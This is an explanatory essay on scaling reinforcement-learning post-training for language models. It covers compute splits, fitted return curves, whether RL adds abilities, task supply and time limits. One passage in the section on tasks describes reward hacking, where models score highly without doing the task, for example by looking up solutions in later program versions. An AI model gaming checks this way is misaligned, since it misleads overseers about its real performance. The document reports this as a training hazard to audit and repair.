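Here *a* is the gain from multiplying pre-training by ten, and *b* is the gain from multiplying post-training by ten. The developer has a fixed total to divide. A small extra amount of compute adds a gain proportional to *a*/*P* if it goes to pre-training and *b*/*R* if it goes to post-training. If one of these is larger, moving compute to that stage improves the model, so at the best split they must be equal. That gives *R*/*P* = *b*/*a*, and

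best post-training share = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

In this model, the best share doesn't depend on the size of the budget. A developer with a hundred times as much compute should use the same share. Once developers reach that share, they should grow both stages exactly as fast as the budget.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* proves the same rule for dividing compute between training a model and running it. In its example, saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes two extra orders of magnitude of inference compute, and the developer has 300 units to divide. With 150 on each, it could raise training by 0.1 orders of magnitude, cut inference by 0.2, and get the same performance with a total of 283 units. With 200 on training and 100 on inference, the same change would raise the total to 315. The two-to-one trade only has to hold near the split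 the developer is using.

The rule explains why developers expanded post-training so quickly. Giving post-training 1% of training compute is best only if a tenfold increase in post-training helps about a hundredth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training. That may have been roughly true before 2024. Once reasoning training arrived, Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training. In the model, this means that *b* is at least as large as *a*, so the best share jumped to 50% or more, far above the share developers were using.

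Ord's figures suggest a lower share. Ord concludes from a chain of rough estimates that a gain requiring 100 times more pre-training would take about a million times more RL. That is six orders of magnitude of RL for two of pre-training, so *b* is a third of *a* and the best share is 25%.

Spending 25% of compute on post-training instead of 50% makes little difference. If *a* and *b* are equal, a developer at 25% needs only 15% more total compute to match one at 50%. At 10% it needs 1.7 times as much, and at 1% five times as much. Moving from a 1% share to the best one is a one-time gain equivalent to a fivefold increase in total compute, or about 14 months of growth at 4× a year. With Ord's ratio, the gain is equivalent to only a 1.8-fold increase, or about five months of growth.

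Progress also slows sharply once post-training has caught up with pre-training. Suppose again that *a* and *b* are equal, and that pre-training compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year while post-training compute grows by 3. Performance then rises by 3.6 units a year. When both grow by 0.6, it rises by 1.2 units a year, a third as fast. With Ord's ratio, progress slows to half its earlier rate. Each tenfold increase in post-training compute still adds as much as before, but the developer's budget allows far fewer of them each year.

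### Where the simple model breaks down

A logarithm rises without limit, but test scores do not, and perhaps neither do the skills behind them. If returns to post-training approach a ceiling, as they do in the curves Khatri and colleagues fitted, *b* shrinks as post-training grows. The best share for post-training then falls as the budget grows, so post-training should eventually grow more slowly than the total, even if chips are plentiful.

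Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, found that the best share changes direction. They studied networks simple enough to describe with equations. Pre-training finds the useful features, and the network then learns to make a sequence of six yes-or-no decisions. Fine-tuning corrects each decision separately, though some of the corrections are wrong. RL gives a reward only if all six decisions are right. A network that guesses gets all six right once in 64 attempts on average, so RL makes little progress at first.

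When Patel and colleagues optimised pre-training, fine-tuning and RL together in single-layer networks, pre-training received the largest share of compute. As the budget grew, RL's share first rose and then fell, partly because longer fine-tuning improved the level that RL eventually reached. Fine-tuning is also part of post-training, so the total post-training share doesn't necessarily fall with RL's. Single-layer networks are much simpler than large language models, so the result is better evidence that the best share can change than of which way it changes for GPT or Claude.

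The stages can also affect each other, which a sum of two separate logarithms rules out. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess, where it was feasible to vary both stages. They pre-trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them on chains of possible moves and ran RL on chess puzzles. Models with more pre-training scored higher after the same amount of RL, and they also gained more from each further tenfold increase in RL, which means that *b* in the formula rises with pre-training.

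This makes freezing the base model a worse choice than the simple model suggests, because the developer also gives up better returns to RL. Shen and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate the best split at different budgets. RL's best share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was best. With that increase in share, RL compute would grow only 1.4 times as much as the budget over the whole range, so a constant share is still a fair approximation.

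They found the same interaction in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematics, but they caution against applying the chess numbers to language models, because their chess models use a vocabulary of 81 tokens and a program can check every move. The best share also depends on the measure of success. RL clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt. For the larger models, it did little to raise the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and more pre-training was often a better use of compute by that measure.

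*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) provides some evidence that the effect of post-training depends on model size. It reports that, among models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models learned more efficiently during RL on mathematics problems.

Finally, a FLOP of RL usually takes more time and money than a FLOP of pre-training. Suppose pre-training runs at 30% of the chips' peak speed and RL at 10%, both within the ranges that Epoch AI assumes. A post-training share of 10% measured in FLOP is then 25% measured in chip-hours, and tripling post-training raises the budget by 50% instead of 20%. The budget formula still works if the share is measured in the same unit as the budget. The best split also changes. If *a* and *b* are equal, a developer gets the most performance per dollar by spending equally on pre-training and RL, which at these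 speeds means using three times as many FLOP for pre-training as for RL.

Developers can add chip-hours more easily than calendar time. On the same chips at the same speed, an RL stage that lasts one week would last ten weeks after a tenfold increase in compute and almost two years after another. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, so the developer would need more chips for the second increase. More chips let the model work on more attempts at once, but the next RL step can't start until the model has finished enough of the current attempts, and it writes each attempt one token at a time.

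## What diminishing returns means, and what measured curves show

People use "diminishing returns" to describe both log-linear and saturating returns to post-training. With log-linear returns, progress slows only when compute grows more slowly, whereas with saturating returns it slows even on an unlimited budget. Researchers have measured curves of both shapes, mostly with small models.

### Four meanings of diminishing returns

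In its mildest sense, diminishing returns means that each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a test score. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) then adds 10 points for 9,000 more GPU-hours, and the next 10 points take 90,000 more. Every log-linear curve has this property. Pre-training has a similar one. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* explains that pre-training loss falls as a power law of compute, so each tenfold increase lowers it by the same percentage. Developers have responded for years by making their training runs exponentially larger.

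Saturation is more serious, because each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds less than the one before. The first tenfold increase might add 10 points, the next 6 and the one after that 2, so exponential growth in compute no longer produces steady progress.

Post-training can also keep improving a model and still be a worse use of compute than something else, such as more pre-training or, in Toby Ord's comparison, longer answers. In every run of the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, RL raised the model's chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt. But for a model with 20 million parameters, the best split between pre-training and RL gave RL only 5% of the compute at small budgets, rising to 32% at large ones.

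Finally, a point on a benchmark may be worth less or more to users than the point before it. For example, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%, so the last four points raise the success rate by about twice as much as the five before them.

The argument for a slowdown requires only the mildest form of diminishing returns, because with log-linear returns, gains slow as soon as growth in compute slows. Saturation would make the slowdown sharper, and the comparison with other uses of compute would determine how developers respond. The argument might not hold if each multiplication of compute brought a larger gain than the last, which can happen early in a run.

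### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

Khatri and colleagues describe RL runs with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate (the fraction of attempts at a set of problems that succeed) after the developer has used compute C on RL. R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, because Cmid/C is then 1 and the denominator is 2. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. These values are specific to one model and one set of training problems.

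The log-linear law is simpler:

R(C) = Rref + b × log(C/Cref)

Here Rref is the pass rate at some reference amount of compute, Cref, and b is the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in compute. This law eventually predicts pass rates above 100%, so it can describe only part of a run. Shen and colleagues derive it as an approximation to the sigmoid before the curve flattens.

An invented run with R0 = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours has a pass rate of 0.2 + 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.40 at 10,000 hours and 0.2 + 0.4 ÷ 1.33 = 0.50 at 30,000 hours. The table compares this run with a log-linear curve that gains 0.10 each time compute triples, and with a second sigmoid that has a ceiling of 1.0, a B of 2/3 and a Cmid of about 52,000 hours.

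| GPU-hours | Sigmoid, ceiling 0.6 | Sigmoid, ceiling 1.0 | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,111 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 3,333 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 30,000 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 90,000 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 270,000 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Tripling the first run's compute from 10,000 to 30,000 hours adds 0.10. The next two triplings add 0.06 and 0.03, and all further compute together would add less than 0.02. The tripling just before 10,000 hours also added 0.10, so a researcher who stopped at 30,000 hours would have seen two equal gains in a row and could reasonably have concluded that returns were log-linear.

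The two sigmoids never differ by more than 0.02 up to 10,000 hours, which noise could easily hide. But after that, the first run can gain at most another 0.20 and the second another 0.60. A short run therefore gives a much better estimate of the current slope than of the ceiling. Shen and colleagues used the log-linear law for this reason. Most of their runs ended while the curve was still rising, and only those of their 20-million-parameter model lasted long enough to fit a sigmoid.

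### How measured runs behave

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to find out how predictable RL is. They trained mainly on about 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them, and regularly tested the model with 16 attempts at each. Most experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and took up to 16,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours on the same model. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a sigmoid fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the pass rate up to 45,000.

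The ceiling depended heavily on the training recipe. In one early comparison, computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. By comparison, three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL is very sensitive to this mismatch, and greater precision reduces it.

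Changing the loss function, the formula that turns scores into changes in the weights, also raised the ceiling. Larger batches and longer attempts raised it too, although both slowed progress at first. A model allowed 32,000 tokens per attempt started behind one limited to 14,000 but later overtook it. Scout, the larger model, surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model used.

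Other choices mainly changed how fast the run approached its ceiling. These included how the training program averages the loss over attempts, rescales the scores, and schedules generation and updating so that fewer chips sit idle. But the choices don't divide neatly into those that change the ceiling and those that change the speed. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling at different speeds. Even the 32-bit calculation made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model by then, though it still helped Scout.

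So when a run flattens, it shows that more training with the same model, problems and method would add little, but the developer can change any of the three. Small experiments are also a poor guide to choosing a method, because some methods that led at low compute fell behind as compute increased.

Tan, Geng and colleagues, in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied model size much more widely. They applied RL to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and tested them on 500 others. In total they trained 63 models. They tracked the failure rate L, which is one minus the pass rate, and found that it followed a power law:

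log L = −k × log C + E

E sets the starting level, and k measures how efficiently the model learns. With k = 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the failure rate by about 21%. A model that fails 60% of the time would fail 48%, 38% and 30% of the time after one, two and three such increases. Its success rate would rise by 12 points, then 10, then 8. These gains shrink much more slowly than those in the invented run, and the law puts no ceiling below 100% on the success rate.

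The saturation in this study is in model size. Larger models learned more efficiently, but their learning efficiency, k, grew more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues model k as Kmax ÷ (1 + N0/N), where N is the number of parameters, Kmax is the limit that k approaches, and N0 is the size at which k reaches half that limit. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one because a smaller model completes more training steps. The study tested only one model above 32 billion parameters, so the limit is an extrapolation. The power law is better supported. Fits to the smaller models predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's results, and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters followed a law of the same form.

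A sigmoid with a ceiling near 0.6 and a power law with a ceiling of 1 can't both hold for very long runs, yet each fitted its own data very well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good fit is weak evidence for a particular curve. The team trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Each of the 200 steps used 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. A sigmoid and a log-linear law both fitted the results almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable.

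Cheng and colleagues continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics-only model stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The other model began to flatten, and the sigmoid predicted its average score better. Both laws predicted scores reliably for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less reliably for programming and planning, where scores moved unevenly. Cheng and colleagues note that the sigmoid's plateau typically appears only at more compute than most RL runs use, although the curve can start to bend sooner, as it did in their second run.

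Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, found a much earlier plateau. GRPO is the common form of RL that compares several attempts at the same problem. Four models of 3 billion to 8 billion parameters made 70–80% of their improvement in roughly the first fifth of a single pass through the training problems. The curves flattened even on a logarithmic scale, so these runs did saturate. The 70–80% figure alone would be weak evidence of saturation, because a log-linear curve running from step 1 to step 1,000 also makes 77% of its gain in the first 200 steps.

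The training setup may explain why the models Ghosh and colleagues trained saturated so soon. They trained only a small set of added weights and froze each model's original weights, which saves memory but limits how much the model can change. Khatri and colleagues updated the whole model, trained on the same problems many times, and still saw gains after tens of thousands of GPU-hours.

### Whether RL adds abilities or draws out existing ones

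One proposed cause of a ceiling is that RL mainly makes a model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. If so, pre-training determines which problems a model can solve at all, and RL can only make it solve those problems reliably.

Researchers test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per attempt becomes a 92% chance over 256 attempts, so a large k reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

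Suppose a base model, meaning the model before RL, solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. RL raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Average success on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but their base models caught up and overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, the pass rate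 on the training problems rose from 26% to 43% while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass every test by guessing. The base model also assigned high probability to the reasoning the trained model produced.

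But if the base model's abilities set the ceiling, these runs ended far below it. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on competition-style mathematics. With all six, the trained model's success rate on a single attempt was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Even on their view, RL could still gain a lot by making existing abilities reliable. They also left open whether longer training or tasks with many steps would change the result.

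ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours, is the usual counterexample. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL's creators argue that prolonged RL let the model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that this evidence came from puzzles on which the base model did poorly. In that paper's own experiments, training in stages let a model solve every problem in a synthetic family designed to require new strategies.

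The base model's starting ability may explain much of the disagreement. When Cheng and colleagues gave their models 1,024 attempts, the most common result was the one Yue and colleagues had found, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training data also made a difference, reversing the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

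Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that the base and trained models used on 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, down from the base model's 3.2. In 12.7% of its responses, it used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts can easily miss a rare strategy. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that RL can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has, so higher pass@k is weaker evidence of new abilities than it first appears.

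Shen and colleagues could study RL's effects in more detail because a chess program can check every move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already tended to choose. On hard puzzles, it raised the probability of some correct moves that had started below 5%, but also of wrong moves.

Long tasks weaken the idea that a model has a fixed set of abilities. If a solution takes 30 steps and the base model would get each one right half the time, it will produce the whole solution about once in a billion attempts. In one sense the base model could already do the task, but too rarely to be useful.

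Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found something similar in tasks where a model acts, sees the result and acts again. The trained model's individual actions were plausible under the base model, but its complete sequences were very unlikely, and it stayed ahead of the base model at every k they tested. It chose the better individual action in only 43% of situations in a grid game and 47% in programming. After a mistake, those figures rose to 66% and 67%, so it had mainly learned to recover. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when only a few actions were allowed.

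*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of texts. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the first, the base model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts and the RL-trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and missed one that the base model solved. This evidence is thin, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if the two models were equally good. The trained model did no better than the base model on mathematics, but its training hadn't included mathematics.

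One definite limit of RL is that a model learns nothing from a problem on which all its attempts fail. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models learning to change course after their own failures. With too few successes in training, RL only strengthened the model's existing habit. Above a threshold of successes, the model learned the new behaviour and applied it more widely. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on luck. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 basic skills in agents that operate a computer by typed commands, and found that skills rare before RL tended to stay rare after it.

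Developers can work around this limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes giving a model a little guidance from a teacher on problems slightly too hard for it, so that some of its attempts succeed and RL can reinforce them. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RL. A better pre-trained model also succeeds more often from the start, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that more pre-training makes later RL more productive.

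RL probably gets most of its gains in mathematics by making existing abilities reliable, while on long tasks it can produce behaviour that the base model would almost never show. A ceiling is therefore plausible for a fixed base model and a fixed set of problems, but this doesn't show how much compute it would take to reach it.

### From small open models to the largest runs

No published RL curve comes close to the scale of the largest runs. Tan and colleagues used at most around 1e20 FLOP in a run, less than a thousandth of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1's RL. Khatri and colleagues' far larger run took 100,000 GB200-hours, or about 250,000 H100-hours, since a GB200 has roughly two and a half times the peak speed of an H100. If half of the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 went to RL, xAI used about 500 times as much compute as that run.

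A factor of 500 is more than five triplings, and in the invented example two almost identical curves diverged to pass rates of 0.59 and 0.80 after three. Khatri and colleagues checked their forecasts over a factor of two to three, and Cheng and colleagues over a factor of two. Researchers have tested the laws for pre-training loss over about eight orders of magnitude, so developers can plan a large pre-training run from small ones with much more confidence.

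Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that single-attempt success and pass@16 on the training problems grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps, and that accuracy on tasks outside the training data rose smoothly. This suggests that log-linear returns also occur in large models, but Meta measured RL in steps and gave no figure for compute. The pass@16 result also does little to settle the dispute over new abilities, because Yue and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues usually found losses at much larger k.

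Large developers also change their methods, models and problems between releases, and each change can start a new curve with a higher ceiling. Their progress could therefore look log-linear across releases even if every individual run saturated. A big improvement between two releases may also come more from a better method than from the extra compute.

Mathematics suits RL unusually well because a program can check the answers, but gains there may not carry over to other work. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved performance on other mathematics tests, did little for programming and science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Khatri and colleagues got smooth, predictable curves for both mathematics and programming when they trained on both together, which suggests that developers can partly avoid this narrowness by using a broader mix of problems.

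The evidence is strong enough to support the part of the argument that depends on log-linear returns. In every study, later gains took far more compute than earlier ones, and none found a long stretch in which each multiplication of compute brought a larger gain than the last. The evidence is too weak to show whether the largest runs are close to saturation. The measured ceilings also apply to a fixed set of problems, so a developer whose model has learned most of what it can from one set may be able to raise the ceiling with harder problems, if it can find enough of them.

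## What post-training needs besides compute

Any of four limits could slow post-training even when a developer has compute to spare. Developers have to construct most RL tasks from scratch, whereas pre-training could draw on text from the whole internet. RL also gets little information from each attempt, takes time that extra chips can't shorten, and may improve a model mainly at the kinds of work it practises.

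### Tasks and environments

An RL task is an instruction plus a checker that scores the result. The model attempts the task in an environment, made up of the actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files and software those actions affect. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment suppliers in early 2026, give a copy of Excel as an example. The model gets a sheet of raw data and has to build a table of revenue by region, and the checker compares the table with a reference solution. The same copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks. In programming, an environment often holds a single task, such as fixing a bug in one version of a program.

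A task is useful only if the model sometimes solves it. In a simple form of RL, the training program compares each attempt's score with the average for that task. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. When all eight score the same, every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts give a mixed result is

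1 − *p*^*n* − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that solves a task 2% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts and a 73% chance in 64. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Training therefore uses up tasks as the model improves. Some tasks that were too hard at first become useful later, but a developer who keeps scaling up RL needs a steady supply of harder ones.

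Programming tasks are the easiest to produce in bulk, because public code already comes with a record of problems, solutions and tests. SemiAnalysis describes an automated pipeline, SWE-rebench, that started from 450,000 proposed changes to public programs. It selected changes that solved a described problem and included tests, then ran those tests before and after each change. It kept only the changes that made a failing test pass without breaking anything else. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667, to train V3.2. Developers can create more tasks by inserting bugs into working programs.

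Office work has no comparable public record, so suppliers copy the software, and accountants, lawyers or doctors write the tasks and the scoring criteria. Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

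Developers don't publish how many tasks they have, but suppliers' revenue has grown very fast. Fleet, which builds copies of popular apps, increased its annualised revenue from $1 million to more than $60 million within months, The Information reported in 2026. *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Snorkel AI's data business grew more than 18-fold in its first year, to an annual rate of $375 million. Snorkel relies on tens of thousands of experts to write its tasks.

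*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimated how much developers should be willing to pay for a task. It assumed 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4's output. At that price, a task uses $480 of compute in one run, or $2,400 over five runs. Saving a few hundred dollars on a task makes little sense if a bad one wastes $2,400 of compute. The true figure may be lower, because the three run a company that sells environments and xAI's price to customers is probably well above its own cost. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. The prices Barber and Denain heard a few months later were mostly below that.

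The number of tasks doesn't have to grow as fast as compute if attempts get longer. Erdil and colleagues cite fivefold yearly growth in the length of attempts. At that rate, a developer who increased RL compute tenfold in a year would need only about twice as many tasks, provided the tasks were hard enough to justify attempts five times as long.

Task quality has been harder to scale than quantity. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution in a later version of the program. A checker that accepts this teaches the model to cheat. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit that found 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks open to this kind of cheating. Checkers can also reject correct work, which can make a task look unsolvable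 and waste every attempt at it. The same paper cites OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks in one public programming benchmark were broken, and the company's finding that more than half of 138 hard tasks in another rejected correct solutions.

Developers can find and repair many of these faults. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that, on artificial websites built for training, automated checking and repair cut the share of impossible tasks among those marked feasible from 12.4% to 2.3%. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tasks in which a model diagnoses faulty AI training runs. In an early version, a simple keyword rule got a perfect score because the task descriptions gave away the answers. After repairs, the same rule scored 0.296.

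### One bit per attempt

Even with perfect tasks, RL gets far less information from its compute than pre-training does. Toby Ord estimates the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess a lot from the preceding text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pre-training.

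A pass-or-fail score carries at most 1 bit, however long the attempt was. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the score carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. This is 1 bit at a 50% success rate, 0.47 at 10% and 0.14 at 2%. Very easy tasks are just as uninformative as very hard ones, which makes it expensive to raise a model's reliability from 98% to 99%.

Ord assumes that the first reasoning models used roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt. Pre-training on that much text supplies about 30,000 bits of information, by his figure of 3 bits per token, while the score for one attempt supplies at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. The 1.8e23 FLOP estimated from DeepSeek-R1's chip-hours would have generated about 600 billion tokens, or 60 million attempts of this length. Their scores would contain less than 8 megabytes of information, while pre-training on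 14.8 trillion tokens supplied about 5.5 terabytes at Ord's rate.

The gap widens as tasks get longer. Ord guesses that a model needs about a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. If the model gets one bit of information from those million tokens, that is about a three-millionth of what pre-training supplies per token. On a month-long project, the model would do all the work and learn only whether it succeeded.

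One reply is to give more detailed scores. Most tasks in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* have several parts that a program checks separately, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit. This helps, but even 30 independent checks would yield at most 30 bits from a 10,000-token attempt, a thousandth of what pre-training gets from the same number of tokens. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

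Another reply is that the bits from RL are much more valuable. Most information in pre-training concerns details such as which of two synonyms an author chose, whereas an RL score measures success at the task itself. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, points out that RL often produces large gains in as few as ten steps, which pre-training practically never does. It adds that RL works better in practice than fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, even though fine-tuning gets a signal from every token and should win easily if the number of bits were decisive. Ord accepts that bits differ in value and that his figures are only upper limits on learning.

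According to the same post, though, RL can move a model only a short way from where it starts. A few bits of well-targeted information are enough to teach a model to use what it knows, but not to teach it a language. Developers therefore add mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the RL tasks, so that it has some chance of succeeding at them when RL begins.

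Distillation avoids the problem for every model after the first. Once one model has found a 10,000-token solution, another can learn from all 10,000 tokens. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from May 2025, cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on 1,000 chains of reasoning performed comparably to models trained with RL. Developers can also use one model's successful attempts in the mid-training of the next, as SemiAnalysis reports OpenAI does. But some model has to find each solution first, so a developer working on tasks that no model can yet do reliably still has to do the full search.

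The success of RL since 2024 rules out the strongest version of Ord's argument, that so few bits of information could never produce large gains. A weaker version, that each score takes more compute as tasks get longer, still holds. The measured scaling curves mostly don't show this increase because each curve covers a fixed set of fairly short problems.

### Experiments and calendar time

Developers also have to find out which tasks, scoring methods and settings work. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that this might take many parallel experiments and cost far more than the final run. If this overhead persists, it will limit how far developers can scale post-training. Final runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If the other nine tenths stayed constant, making final runs ten times as large would raise the total by a factor of only 1.9. If experiments had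 to grow in proportion, the total would rise tenfold.

Developers probably need some large experiments as well as small ones, because Khatri and colleagues found that small experiments are an unreliable guide to large runs. But Epoch AI expected the overhead from experiments to shrink as the methods matured, and a developer that trusts its recipe can skip many of the tests.

More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but they shorten a single run much less, because its tokens and updates have to come in order. Suppose a run takes 500 steps, the model writes 100 tokens a second, and each step waits for its attempts to finish. The table starts from 100,000 tokens per attempt, which Erdil and colleagues considered typical of the most advanced tasks in August 2025. Each later row multiplies the previous length by five, their figure for one year's growth.

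| Tokens per attempt | Time per attempt | Time for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 6 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 29 days |
| 2.5 million | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 12.5 million | 35 hours | 2 years |

The last run would take far longer than the nine months or so that Epoch AI considers worthwhile, no matter how many chips the developer had. The table is only an illustration, and it leaves out time spent waiting for programs to run. Generating new attempts while updating the model saves some time, but RL on language models becomes unstable when the attempts come from a version of the model that is too old.

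Larger models lengthen the delay. For each token, the chips have to fetch more weights from memory and do more arithmetic, so the model generates tokens more slowly. At 50 tokens a second instead of 100, all the times in the table double. Spreading the model over more chips recovers some speed, but those chips then have to exchange results for every token. Harder tasks add to the delay because they need more attempts, and as SemiAnalysis notes, running more attempts at once slows each one down. Larger models partly make up for the delay by learning more from each step.

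### Beyond mathematics and code

Tasks would constrain post-training much less if practice in one field improved a model in others. In May 2025, *Slowdown After 2028* found no public evidence that the gains from RL extended far beyond competition mathematics and programming. Ord expects the gains to stay narrow. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, and early GPT models surprised their developers with new abilities. RL trains only the skills the developer selects, and the few bits of information it provides may deepen those skills without broadening the model.

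Later experiments found some transfer, but it was unpredictable. Cheng and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-3-12B the same mathematics training as Qwen3-14B. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other fields one model improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but did not help in every other field.

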